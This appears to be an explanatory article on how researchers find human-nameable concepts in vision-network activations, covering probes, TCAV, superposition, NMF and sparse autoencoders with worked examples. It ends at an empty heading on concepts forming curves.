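# Finding which human-nameable concepts a vision model's activations represent

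## What it means for a vision network to represent a concept

A vision network is a computer model that passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces are its activations. Training adjusts the network until its output is useful, so the activations take whatever values help, and no one assigns them a meaning. Researchers try to establish which nameable properties of an image, such as "sky", "wheel" or "striped", the activations encode. They often begin by fitting the activations with a large set of recurring patterns, found by an algorithm that needs no labels. They then test which of those patterns match properties that people can name. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from neuroscientists, who have long worked on a similar problem with measured brain responses.

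### From a photograph to activations

A colour photograph of a boat on a lake under a clear sky, 224 by 224 pixels in size, enters a vision network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Many current vision networks are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted from language processing in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. If the patches are 14 pixels wide, this photograph gives a grid of 16 × 16 = 256 patches, each holding 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. The network multiplies each patch's 588 numbers by a matrix learned in training to produce a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, then adds a second vector that marks the patch's position in the image.

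In DINOv2-B, a widely used network trained without labels, each vector has 768 numbers. An image has 256 patch vectors, one class token that can represent the whole image, and four registers, which are spare vectors with no location in the image. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this total of 261 vectors per image in its study of the network.

Each layer updates all 261 vectors in two steps. First, an operation called attention mixes information between them, so that the vector for a patch of hull also depends on the water around it. A small network then processes each vector separately. A transformer of this size has 12 such layers, and after each one the photograph is represented by 261 × 768 = 200,448 activations.

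Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the term "patch embedding" only for the vectors that enter the first layer. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses it more broadly, for the activation vector at one location in any intermediate layer. This broader sense is the relevant one for finding concepts, and it also fits convolutional networks, an older design whose layers produce a grid of vectors.

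### Concepts as directions

A patch embedding of 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 axes. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of changes: somewhat more on one axis, somewhat less on another, and so on through all 768. To claim that "sky" is a direction is to claim that, as a patch contains more sky, its embedding moves the same way whatever else the patch shows. Doumanoglou and colleagues use sky and boat as their illustration. A patch at the edge of the sail contains some of each, and its embedding is

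x = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + other contents,

where s₁ and s₂ are vectors of length one that point in the sky and boat directions, and α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of the two concepts. To read off α₁, one multiplies each number in x by a suitable weight and adds up the products, an operation called the inner product. The best weights for reading sky generally differ from s₁ because they must also cancel the other contents, so a concept has both an encoding direction and a decoding direction.

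The linear representation hypothesis extends this picture to everything in the embedding. In the form that Fel and colleagues adopt, x = zD. Here D is a dictionary of c directions and z, the code, lists how strongly each one is present. Three conditions apply:

- The dictionary has far more directions than the embedding has numbers.
- Any two directions are nearly at right angles, meaning that the inner product of two unit-length directions stays below some small value.
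- Only a few entries of z differ from zero.

Fel and colleagues fitted a dictionary of 32,000 directions for DINOv2-B and allowed eight of them per vector, so each patch of the lake photograph would be a weighted sum of eight directions.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a dictionary could satisfy all three conditions and still consist of directions that nobody can interpret. In the wording they work from, the hypothesis also requires each direction to align with a human-interpretable concept. Fitting a dictionary does not show that this requirement is met, so it needs separate evidence.

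Researchers disagree about how well the hypothesis holds. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) cites evidence that simple weighted sums of activations predict many concepts well, and that pushing activations along a concept's direction changes a model's output in the expected way. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) says research has largely confirmed the hypothesis for language models, but *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) still lists it as a conjecture. For vision, Fel and colleagues used it as a working baseline and ended with doubts. Their randomly initialized dictionary became less orthogonal during training, with clusters of similar directions, and the embeddings looked partly dense, where the hypothesis calls for sparse ones. They hypothesize instead that an embedding is a sum of blends between landmarks. One blend might place an image patch as a rabbit among animals, another as brown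 among colours, and another as fluffy among textures. A concept would then be a bounded region of the space, which a direction would only approximate. Most methods for finding concepts still look for directions.

### Why single units mislead

It would be simpler if each of the 768 numbers, or units, stood for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes that ideal for an image classifier, in which one unit responds only to the colour red and another only to a left-facing curve. Some units come close. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reviews studies in which individual units track nameable concepts, and others in which units are no easier to interpret than randomly chosen directions. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists call the same difficulty mixed selectivity,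 and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that in both fields the activity of single neurons is often not enough to explain what a system computes.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space with 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular.

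A layer with two units and three concepts illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart, with sky at (1, 0), boat at (−0.5, 0.87) and tree at (−0.5, −0.87). A patch of pure sky has activations (1, 0). Its inner product is 1 with the sky direction and −0.5 with each of the others, so the reading is correct if the next layer sets negative values to zero. A patch with equal amounts of sky and boat has activations (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts read 0.5, half their true strength. This error is called interference. If all three concepts are present equally, the activations cancel to (0, 0). The arrangement therefore works only when few concepts occur together, which is why the hypothesis includes sparsity. Each concept has a definite direction, but the individual units are hard to interpret, because the first rises with sky and falls with boat and tree, while the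 second rises with boat and falls with tree.

### Starting from a label

In the older way to find a concept's direction, a researcher chooses the concept first. The researcher collects images that contain it and images that do not, records a layer's activations for both sets, and fits a linear probe, which is a list of weights chosen so that the weighted sum of activations is high for the first set and low for the second. The probe's score is its accuracy on images not used to fit it. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky recount in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that neuroscientists had used such models on brain responses since the early 2000s, and that several groups applied them to artificial networks around 2016. One early finding was that object classes are easier to separate with a linear probe in deeper layers.

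Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended the probe into a test of whether a concept influences a network's output, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter when a network classifies a photograph as a zebra, a researcher gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, in some of their experiments as few as 30 images, and fits a linear classifier to a layer's activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. For each zebra photograph, the researcher then computes how fast the zebra score would change if the activations moved a tiny step along v. This rate is ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's activations for photograph x and h is the rest of the network up to the zebra score. The TCAV score is the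 fraction of zebra photographs for which the rate is positive.

Any random collection of images also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fitting, typically 500 times against different random images, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they found that stripes mattered for classifying zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

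With either method, researchers find only the concepts they thought to test. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Sex, age and income may all score highly in a network that detects a brain disease, while the network relies on a biological marker that nobody tested. Scoring concepts one at a time would not reveal the omission. Networks also use some concepts for which few researchers would think to assemble a labelled set. For example, Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2 classifies objects partly by using what they call "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active all over an image except on the object in question.

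The alternative is to learn the concepts first and name them afterwards. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) describes the general scheme, in which an algorithm fits a dictionary to the activations without annotations, and people then name each learned concept by inspecting the images and regions where it is active. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few learned concepts at a time, are a popular way to fit the dictionary. The encode-then-decode approach adds a test of which named concepts researchers can read from the fitted code. Some learned concepts may never get a name. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues see an advantage in starting without names, because researchers examine a nameless direction closely but rarely question one that a probe has already labelled "horse".

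### Readable, separately represented, used

Saying that a network represents stripes can mean that someone can tell from its activations whether an image contains stripes, that one element of the representation is dedicated to stripes, or that the network uses information about stripes to produce its output. Each claim requires different evidence.

A successful probe supports the claim that a concept is readable, but that claim is almost trivial if the probe can be arbitrarily complex. Ivanova and colleagues cite the neuroscientists' phrase "decoding from the retina": a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the eye's raw signals, yet the retina does not recognise objects. Similarly, the raw pixels of the lake photograph already contain the boat. A linear probe is more informative because a later stage could compute the same weighted sum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain this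 for neurons in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (2018). They add that a decoder that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog would work on responses from almost any visual area, including the retina. To show that an area separates cats from dogs, the decoder must succeed on different cats and dogs.

A probe can pass that test and still depend on something other than its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this for 148 object concepts in ResNet50, a convolutional network. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe and collected images that it wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe to detect those false positives. Although its training included no examples of the object, the second probe detected the object in new images with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing.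 The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.44 for the directions for sink and toilet, which share a setting. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from things that accompany the object, so a probe for "boat" could get a good part of its accuracy from detecting water.

Separate representation is a stronger condition than readability. A probe can combine every unit, whereas a single learned concept has to isolate the property on its own, without labels. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) makes this comparison for a physics network. A probe there could combine all 256 dimensions of the representation, so it was expected to outperform any single learned concept. In vision, suppose a dictionary has elements for zebra coats, pinstriped cloth and window blinds,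 but none for stripes in general. A probe could still read "striped" accurately from the three together. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) allows for such cases by matching a labelled concept, such as "giraffe", to either one learned concept or a small group of them.

A probe can rate a concept as important even when the network doesn't use it, as Rane and colleagues showed. They trained one skin-cancer classifier on ordinary images and others on images in which some melanomas had an artificial microscope-lens artifact. The ordinary classifier's training images didn't contain the artifact, so it cannot have learned to rely on it. When they showed it images with the artifact, its early layers carried information about the artifact because it was visible in the input, but almost none remained from four layers before the output onwards.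 Linear probes and concept activation vectors nevertheless rated the artifact as important. The probe's score rose as the artifact became more strongly associated with melanoma in the test images, reaching 12% of the total importance shared among all concepts and diagnoses, although the classifier had not changed. Rane and colleagues' own method, which divides a layer's variation among all the concepts jointly, gave the artifact under 1% in the last two layers.

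Authors use "represent" and related words for different claims, which obscures these differences. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a pattern of activity represents something only if it serves to convey information about it to later stages, which use that information to produce successful behaviour. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats a probe's accuracy as a measure of how far a network has encoded a concept, which is a claim about how well the concept can be read from the activations. The skin-cancer classifier had encoded the microscope artifact by the second standard but had not represented it by the first.

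### Two meanings of "encode" and "decode"

Neuroscientists name their models from the point of view of the stimulus. An encoding model predicts responses from features of the stimulus, for instance the activity of a patch of cortex from the objects in a picture. A decoding model goes the other way, from responses to features, and a probe is a decoding model applied to a network. Autoencoder terminology starts from the activations instead. The encoder computes the code, z = σ(Wx + b), where W and b are fitted weights and σ is a function that typically sets many entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as zD, in the standard form that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out. The names therefore run in opposite directions:

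| What the model computes | In neuroscience | In an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Activations or brain responses, from features or concept strengths | Encoding model | Decoder |
| Features or concept strengths, from activations or brain responses | Decoding model (a probe, for networks) | Encoder |

Decoding and encoding also give different information. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with wav2vec2, a speech network. Decoding probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but we cannot tell from those figures which of the two shapes the activations more. Shen and colleagues therefore fit an encoding model, which predicts a network's activations from all the features together. They then removed one group of features at a time and measured how much the prediction worsened on held-out data. If word identity already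 accounts for everything that grammatical category seemed to explain, removing the category does not worsen the prediction.

An autoencoder's decoder resembles such an encoding model, since both build activations out of weighted features, but the features come from different sources. An encoding model uses properties of the stimulus that researchers define independently of the network, and it has to predict responses it has not seen. An autoencoder rebuilds activations from a code computed from those same activations, even when it is tested on new photographs. With 768 learned concepts and no limit on how many may be active, the code could simply copy the 768 activations and rebuild them perfectly. The sparsity limit prevents this. Fel and colleagues' dictionary accounts for more than 88% of the variance in DINOv2's activations with only eight concepts active per vector, so a short code preserves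 most of what is in the activations. However, this result does not show that anyone could predict that much of the variance from a list of what the photograph contains.

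## Fitting activations with concepts learned without labels

Several algorithms can fit a dictionary to a layer's activations without labels. They constrain the dictionary and the codes differently, and they can return quite different concepts from the same activations.

### From images to a tested fit

The first step is to choose a layer. In a classifier, activations for photographs of the same class become more alike towards the output, so concepts that are distinct in an earlier layer can merge in a later one. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) therefore look in an earlier layer for the components of any late-layer concept that makes no sense to a viewer.

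The images need no labels, but the fit can find only patterns that occur in them. Researchers often fit a general dictionary on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs. To study how a network recognises a single class, Fel, Picard and colleagues used all the images that the network assigned to that class, including those it got wrong. Using only correctly classified images would have left out the concepts behind its mistakes.

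Each image contributes either many patch embeddings or one vector, such as the class token or the average over all patches. Patch embeddings show where in the image a concept is active, and they supply far more data. In *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), one pass through ImageNet gave more than 250 million DINOv2 patch embeddings. A whole-image vector takes less storage but doesn't show where a concept is active. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) fits class tokens and patch embeddings together.

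After the fit, the researcher freezes the dictionary, computes codes for new images and compares the rebuilt activations with the real ones. The usual score is R², which is one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the activations' total squared deviation from their mean. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does only as well as predicting the mean. R² is hard to interpret without knowing the number of active concepts per vector, because allowing more of them generally raises it.

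R² also treats all variance alike, whether or not it matters for the network's task. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) instead tested how well learned concepts could be used to classify images. They started with a ResNet50 that classified ImageNet photographs with 80.9% accuracy. They fitted 3,000 concepts with NMF, measured how similar each image's activations were to every concept, and trained a new linear classifier on those similarities alone. The new classifier reached 79.6% accuracy, and 79.0% with a filter that left about 21 concepts in use per image, so the learned concepts preserved most of the information about the classes.

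### One factorisation, four constraints

Let A be a matrix with one row for each activation vector and one column for each unit. The codes form a matrix U, with one row per vector and one column per learned concept, and the dictionary V has one learned concept per row. Fitting means finding the U and V that minimise the sum of squared differences ‖A − UV‖², so that

A ≈ UV.

Each row of this equation is x = zD from the linear representation hypothesis, with D renamed V. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the proposed methods "only differ in their constraints". The table gives the four main cases.

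| Method | Constraint | What a learned concept is |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | The average of a cluster of activations |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The rows of V have length one and are perpendicular to each other | A direction along which activations vary strongly |
| NMF | No entry of U or V is negative | A component that can be added but never subtracted |
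| SAE | A small network computes U from A, and few entries per row differ from zero | A direction that is active in few vectors at a time |

ACE, introduced in 2019, cuts images into segments, fills the area around each segment with a constant value, and clusters the resulting activations with k-means. Each segment can belong to only one concept, and the filled area can itself affect the activations. CRAFT uses random rectangular crops instead, because networks already encounter crops during training. It averages each crop's activations over all locations, so that grass counts as the same concept whether it is at the top or bottom of an image, and then applies NMF. For images that a ResNet50 classified as "chain saw", Fel, Picard and colleagues obtained concepts they describe as the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

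CRAFT finds the code u of a new image by keeping V fixed and minimising ‖x − uV‖² over non-negative u. If a concept remains unclear, CRAFT selects the 10% of crops with the highest weights for it and runs NMF again on their activations in an earlier layer to divide it into sub-concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a network had labelled "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear while clearing snow.

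Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that all these methods solve the factorisation problem above, which let them compare the methods with the same measures. They ran PCA, k-means and NMF on three networks, with 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. On ResNet50, PCA had the lowest relative error, at 0.54, compared with 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But PCA's concepts changed most when refitted on different subsets of the images, with an instability score of 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. PCA can also miss a concept that is always present, such as a dog's head when every photograph shows it, because the concept contributes nothing to the variance.

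Fel, Boutin and colleagues favoured NMF as a compromise between k-means and PCA. Unlike k-means, it allows several concepts per vector, and on ResNet50 44% of its code entries were zero, compared with none for PCA. They also considered its concepts easier to interpret, because NMF only adds concepts together, which tends to make each one a part of the whole.

### A worked example

Take a layer with three units and a dictionary with two concepts, v₁ = (2, 0, 1) and v₂ = (0, 3, 1). Four images have the codes (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0). Multiplying codes by concepts gives the activations:

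| Image | Code | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 3, 2) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5) |

Suppose a researcher knows there are two concepts and wants to recover them from the activations alone. The rows of A span a plane, and any two concepts that rebuild those rows exactly must lie in that plane. Each candidate therefore has the form a·v₁ + b·v₂ = (2a, 3b, a + b) for some numbers a and b. NMF forbids negative entries, so a and b cannot be negative.

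Image 1 has a zero in its second unit. Its activations are a sum of concepts with non-negative weights, and non-negative terms add up to zero only if they are all zero. Every concept active in image 1 must therefore have b = 0, which makes it a multiple of v₁. By the same argument, the zero in the first unit of image 2 means that every concept active in image 2 is a multiple of v₂. This fixes the two concepts except for their order, which is arbitrary, and their scale, which is free because doubling a concept and halving its codes leaves the product unchanged. Once the order and scale are chosen, the codes are fixed too.

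This argument no longer works if negative numbers are allowed. The sum and difference of v₁ and v₂, (2, 3, 2) and (2, −3, 0), rebuild all four images perfectly with codes (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5), (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.25). Any other two independent vectors in the plane also rebuild them perfectly. PCA, applied here without subtracting the mean, selects perpendicular vectors, approximately (0.43, 0.77, 0.47) and (0.79, −0.57, 0.21), and neither is one of the original concepts. K-means with two clusters groups image 3 with image 2 and returns their average, (1, 3, 1.5), as a concept, although image 3 contains both original concepts equally.

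The solution is no longer unique if the dictionary can contain negative numbers, even when the codes cannot. For example, the concepts (2, −3, 0) and (0, 3, 1) fit the activations perfectly with the non-negative codes (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (0.5, 0.5). This matters for vision transformers, whose activations are often negative, so plain NMF does not apply. Researchers instead use semi-NMF, which requires only the codes to be non-negative, or convex NMF, which also requires each concept to be a weighted average of activation vectors.

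Even NMF finds a unique answer here only because images 1 and 2 each show one concept alone. If every image had contained both, with codes such as (1, 1) and (1, 2), the activations would have been (2, 3, 2) and (2, 6, 3). NMF could then have used those two vectors as the concepts and fit the activations just as well. When sky and sea always occur together, we cannot tell from a perfect reconstruction whether the network separates them.

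### How sparse autoencoders compute their codes

NMF and k-means compute codes through repeated optimisation over the data. An SAE computes them with one layer of a network, so researchers can train it in small batches on hundreds of millions of vectors. With h for the encoder's scores, one per learned concept, and V for the dictionary, the autoencoder equations become:

h = xW + b, z = σ(h), x̂ = zV.

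Training adjusts W, b and V to make ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping z sparse. In the original design, σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative scores with zero, and the training loss includes a penalty λ times the sum of the entries of z. Researchers usually keep every concept at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the codes and enlarging the concepts, without making the codes sparser.

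The penalty has a side effect. If a single concept of length one is present with strength 1, training minimises ½(1 − z)² + λz, and the best value is z = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2, the code reports 0.8, even though it identifies the right concept. Later variants limit the number of active concepts more directly:

- TopK keeps the K highest scores in each vector and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the B × K highest scores in a batch of B vectors, so a complicated patch can use more concepts than a plain one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.
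- JumpReLU gives each concept its own learned threshold θ. A score above θ passes unchanged, and any other becomes zero. The penalty depends on how many concepts are active and not on how strongly, so it does not shrink the codes.

For two patches with scores (2.0, 0.9, 0.3, −1.0) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.5), K = 2 and every θ = 0.5, the codes are:

| Variant | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0) |
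| TopK | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK | (2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

A Matryoshka SAE can use any of these functions but changes the training loss. It puts the concepts in a fixed order and reconstructs x several times, for example from the first 500 concepts, then the first 2,000, then all 8,000. The loss adds up the errors of all the reconstructions. Because the first 500 concepts have to reconstruct x without the rest, they tend to be general, leaving the details to later concepts.

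SAEs fit activations better than the older methods at the same sparsity. Fel, Lubana and colleagues fitted 2,000 concepts to DINOv2's activations with 90% of the code entries at zero. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs reached an R² of about 0.90, compared with 0.67 for semi-NMF and 0.55 for convex NMF.

### Predicting activations from outside features

In every method so far, the codes come from the activations that they are supposed to explain. A different variant takes its features from outside the network. A researcher could, for instance, learn a dictionary from the pixels of the images or from another network's activations, again without labels. The strengths of these features in each image form a matrix F, and a regression finds the weights B for which

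A ≈ FB.

The regression fits B on one set of images and uses it to predict the activations for another. Neuroscientists would call this an encoding model, although its features are unnamed. Unlike reconstruction, it can test whether features defined independently of the network account for the activations.

The toy layer shows the difference between predicting activations and reconstructing them. Suppose the outside features of the four images equal the codes in the table, so that regression recovers B = V. A fifth image has outside features (0, 0.5), for which the regression predicts activations of (0, 1.5, 0.5), but the network produces (1, 1, 1). The squared error is 1.5, half the squared length of the activation vector, so the prediction has failed. Reconstruction would barely reveal this failure, because the best non-negative code for (1, 1, 1), about (0.53, 0.35), gives (1.06, 1.04,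 0.88), with a squared error of 0.02.

With outside features, a researcher can also compare how well two feature sets predict the same activations, or remove features in turn, as Shen and colleagues did for speech. A poor prediction is harder to interpret, because the network may represent something that the outside features omit. A good prediction can come from features that often occur alongside the ones the network responds to. With many features, the regression also needs a penalty on large weights, or it will fit chance patterns in the first set of images.

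### Dictionaries that change between runs

SAE training starts from random values. If the learned concepts reflect the network, a second run on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. To test this, Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained each method four times with different random seeds. They paired the concepts of two dictionaries one to one so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible, then took the average, which is 1 for identical dictionaries. The results for DINOv2 were:

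| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.839 | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.899 | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.674 | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 |

The SAEs with the best reconstructions had the least stable dictionaries. In one comparison of two runs, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its closest match in the other. Anyone who had named that concept and built an explanation on it would have had to redo both after retraining.

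The repair in the last row of the table restricts where a concept can point. In an ordinary SAE, V can contain any direction, including directions far from all real activations. An archetypal SAE requires each concept to be a weighted average of activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors is impractical, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues first reduced the data to 32,000 cluster centres C with k-means. The relaxed version sets

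V = MC + Λ,

where M holds the averaging weights and Λ is a small correction whose size a limit δ controls. Stability rose from 0.542 to 0.927, and R² fell by only 0.002 compared with the TopK SAE.

Part of that stability may come from how training starts. In the published pseudocode, every concept starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres start with the same dictionary. Two further tests do not depend on agreement between runs. In the first, Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared the learned concepts with the directions a classifier's last layer uses to separate classes. For a vision transformer and 32,000 concepts, the average similarity between a class direction and its closest concept was 0.29 with a TopK SAE and 0.50 with the relaxed version. On another network, ConvNeXt, with the same δ but only 512 concepts, the relaxed version scored lower than the TopK SAE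 (0.12 against 0.17).

The second test used collages of four objects, such as different gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. Each method learned exactly as many concepts as there were objects in the set, and was scored on how accurately its best concept for each object indicated that object's presence. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94%, compared with 81% for TopK and 83% for semi-NMF. The two lower scores are less impressive than they look, because with 20 possible objects, each is missing from about 80% of collages, and a concept that is never active would be right that often.

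Choi and colleagues trace the instability to the encoder, which must estimate the best code in a single step. Its errors then affect what the dictionary learns. They demonstrated the problem on artificial activations with 768 dimensions, made from known concepts of which about 60 were active at a time. With 3,072 concepts, a ReLU SAE recovered the dictionary almost perfectly, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the same dictionary but optimising each vector's code separately raised the correlation to 0.98. With 12,288 concepts, a TopK SAE failed to recover the dictionary at all, and optimising the codes made no difference.

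Their method, ConSDL, returns to sparse coding, which predates SAEs, and has no encoder. For each vector it searches for the non-negative code that minimises

½‖x − zV‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … ).

It then adjusts the non-zero entries again without the penalty to undo the shrinkage, and updates the dictionary. Another loss term discourages similar concepts from being active in the same vector. On the artificial data, ConSDL recovered dictionaries and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings that Choi and colleagues tried.

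On real activations from two vision and two language networks, dictionaries from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84, and their codes had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six SAE variants, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best variant on each measure. The six variants did not include the archetypal SAE, so the two repairs have not yet been compared directly.

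Removing parts of the method shows that agreement between seeds can be a misleading measure. On CLIP, a vision network trained on images with captions, sparse coding with the readjustment step but without the similarity term scored 0.85 for dictionary agreement, while the full method scored 0.78. But 5,564 of the 12,288 concepts in the higher-scoring dictionary were near-duplicates, compared with one for the full method.

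Greater stability did not consistently make the concepts better indicators of image classes. Choi and colleagues picked the one or five most informative learned concepts for each class in six image datasets and measured how well they identified the class. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. ConSDL had the best result on CLIP with one concept, but on DINOv2 with five concepts it came sixth of seven:

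| Network and number of concepts | ConSDL | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Best of the six SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| CLIP, five | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2, one | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| DINOv2, five | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

This may be because ConSDL divides concepts more finely. A ReLU SAE on CLIP had one concept for beer-related objects, while ConSDL had five, including bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Five narrow concepts may cover less of a class than five broad ones. The method is also slower to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small networks.

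### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can replace one broad concept with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Choi and colleagues found that on CLIP, ConSDL had a single "golden retriever" concept in a dictionary of 3,072. In a dictionary of 12,288, with more concepts allowed per vector, it had six similar concepts, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept an almost identical retriever concept at both sizes, so splitting depends on the method as well as on dictionary size. Dictionary size also affects how well learned concepts match labelled ones.

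Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad concept stays in the dictionary but stops responding to some of its instances. Suppose a patch of giraffe contains an "animal" direction and a perpendicular "giraffe" direction, each with strength 1. If the dictionary has a concept for each direction, the code has two active entries and a ReLU SAE's penalty is 2λ. If the giraffe concept instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the patch alone with an entry of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Sparse training therefore favours a giraffe concept that includes "animal", along with an "animal" concept that is active for dogs and horses but not for giraffes. Someone who inspects only the strongest examples of the second concept would call it "animal" without noticing that it misses giraffes. The nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE discourages absorption, because the early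 concepts must rebuild giraffes without the more specific concepts that come later.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, dispute the view, often held by researchers, that splitting is evidence that there is no correct dictionary to find. Assuming the linear representation hypothesis holds, they prove that a dictionary too small for all the concepts should, under suitable conditions, recover the most common ones. A larger dictionary should keep these and add rarer ones. If a broad concept disappears through splitting, it should return once the dictionary has room for both it and its narrower versions.

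They tested these predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 concepts on two networks that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the concepts in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary. In three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, the two largest sizes recovered concepts best at every level, and some broad concepts did disappear at middle sizes and then return. These results are evidence that dictionaries don't simply become finer as they grow, but they cover only text.

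### Concepts broken up across patches

Patches in an image are spatially related, but an SAE fits each patch's activations separately, so shuffling these activations across all patches would not change its loss. Training therefore does not favour a concept that covers a whole lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it. The resulting concept maps often have holes, and neighbouring patches of the same object can activate different concepts.

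Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, first confirmed that neighbouring patches carry information about each other. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predicted its activations better than the same number of random patches from the same image. Their repair, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into a smooth part s, which neighbours should share, and a local part r for edges and small objects. The loss includes the term

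Σ wᵢⱼ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²,

summed over pairs of neighbouring patches i and j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of their connection. A matching term encourages the local parts of neighbours to differ. The encoder computes the smooth part of a patch from its neighbours alone, without the patch itself, and the local part from whatever activation is left over.

Mencattini and colleagues trained Spatial-SAE and ordinary SAEs on DINOv2 activations for ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined and labelled every region. For each label, they took the learned concept that detected it best and divided its F1 score, which combines missed patches and false alarms, by that of a linear probe. With TopK, this ratio was 57.5% for the ordinary SAE and 65.4% for Spatial-SAE. Spatial-SAE also scored 25.9, compared with 15.5, on a measure of whether patches in the same region have more similar codes than equally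 distant patches in different regions. It reconstructed activations less accurately, especially in fine detail, with an R² that was 0.11 lower than the ordinary SAE's for patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 lower for those that change quickly.

The labelled regions are continuous, so smoother maps would tend to match them better whatever the network represents. Tests on artificial data with known concepts partly answer this concern. With TopK, Spatial-SAE recovered the true concepts better in all 300 matched comparisons, although the data were also designed to have smooth and local components. Smooth concepts remain difficult to interpret, because when one is active at a patch, the evidence comes from the surrounding patches and does not establish that the concept is present in that patch's own activations.

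### Concepts that form curves or surfaces

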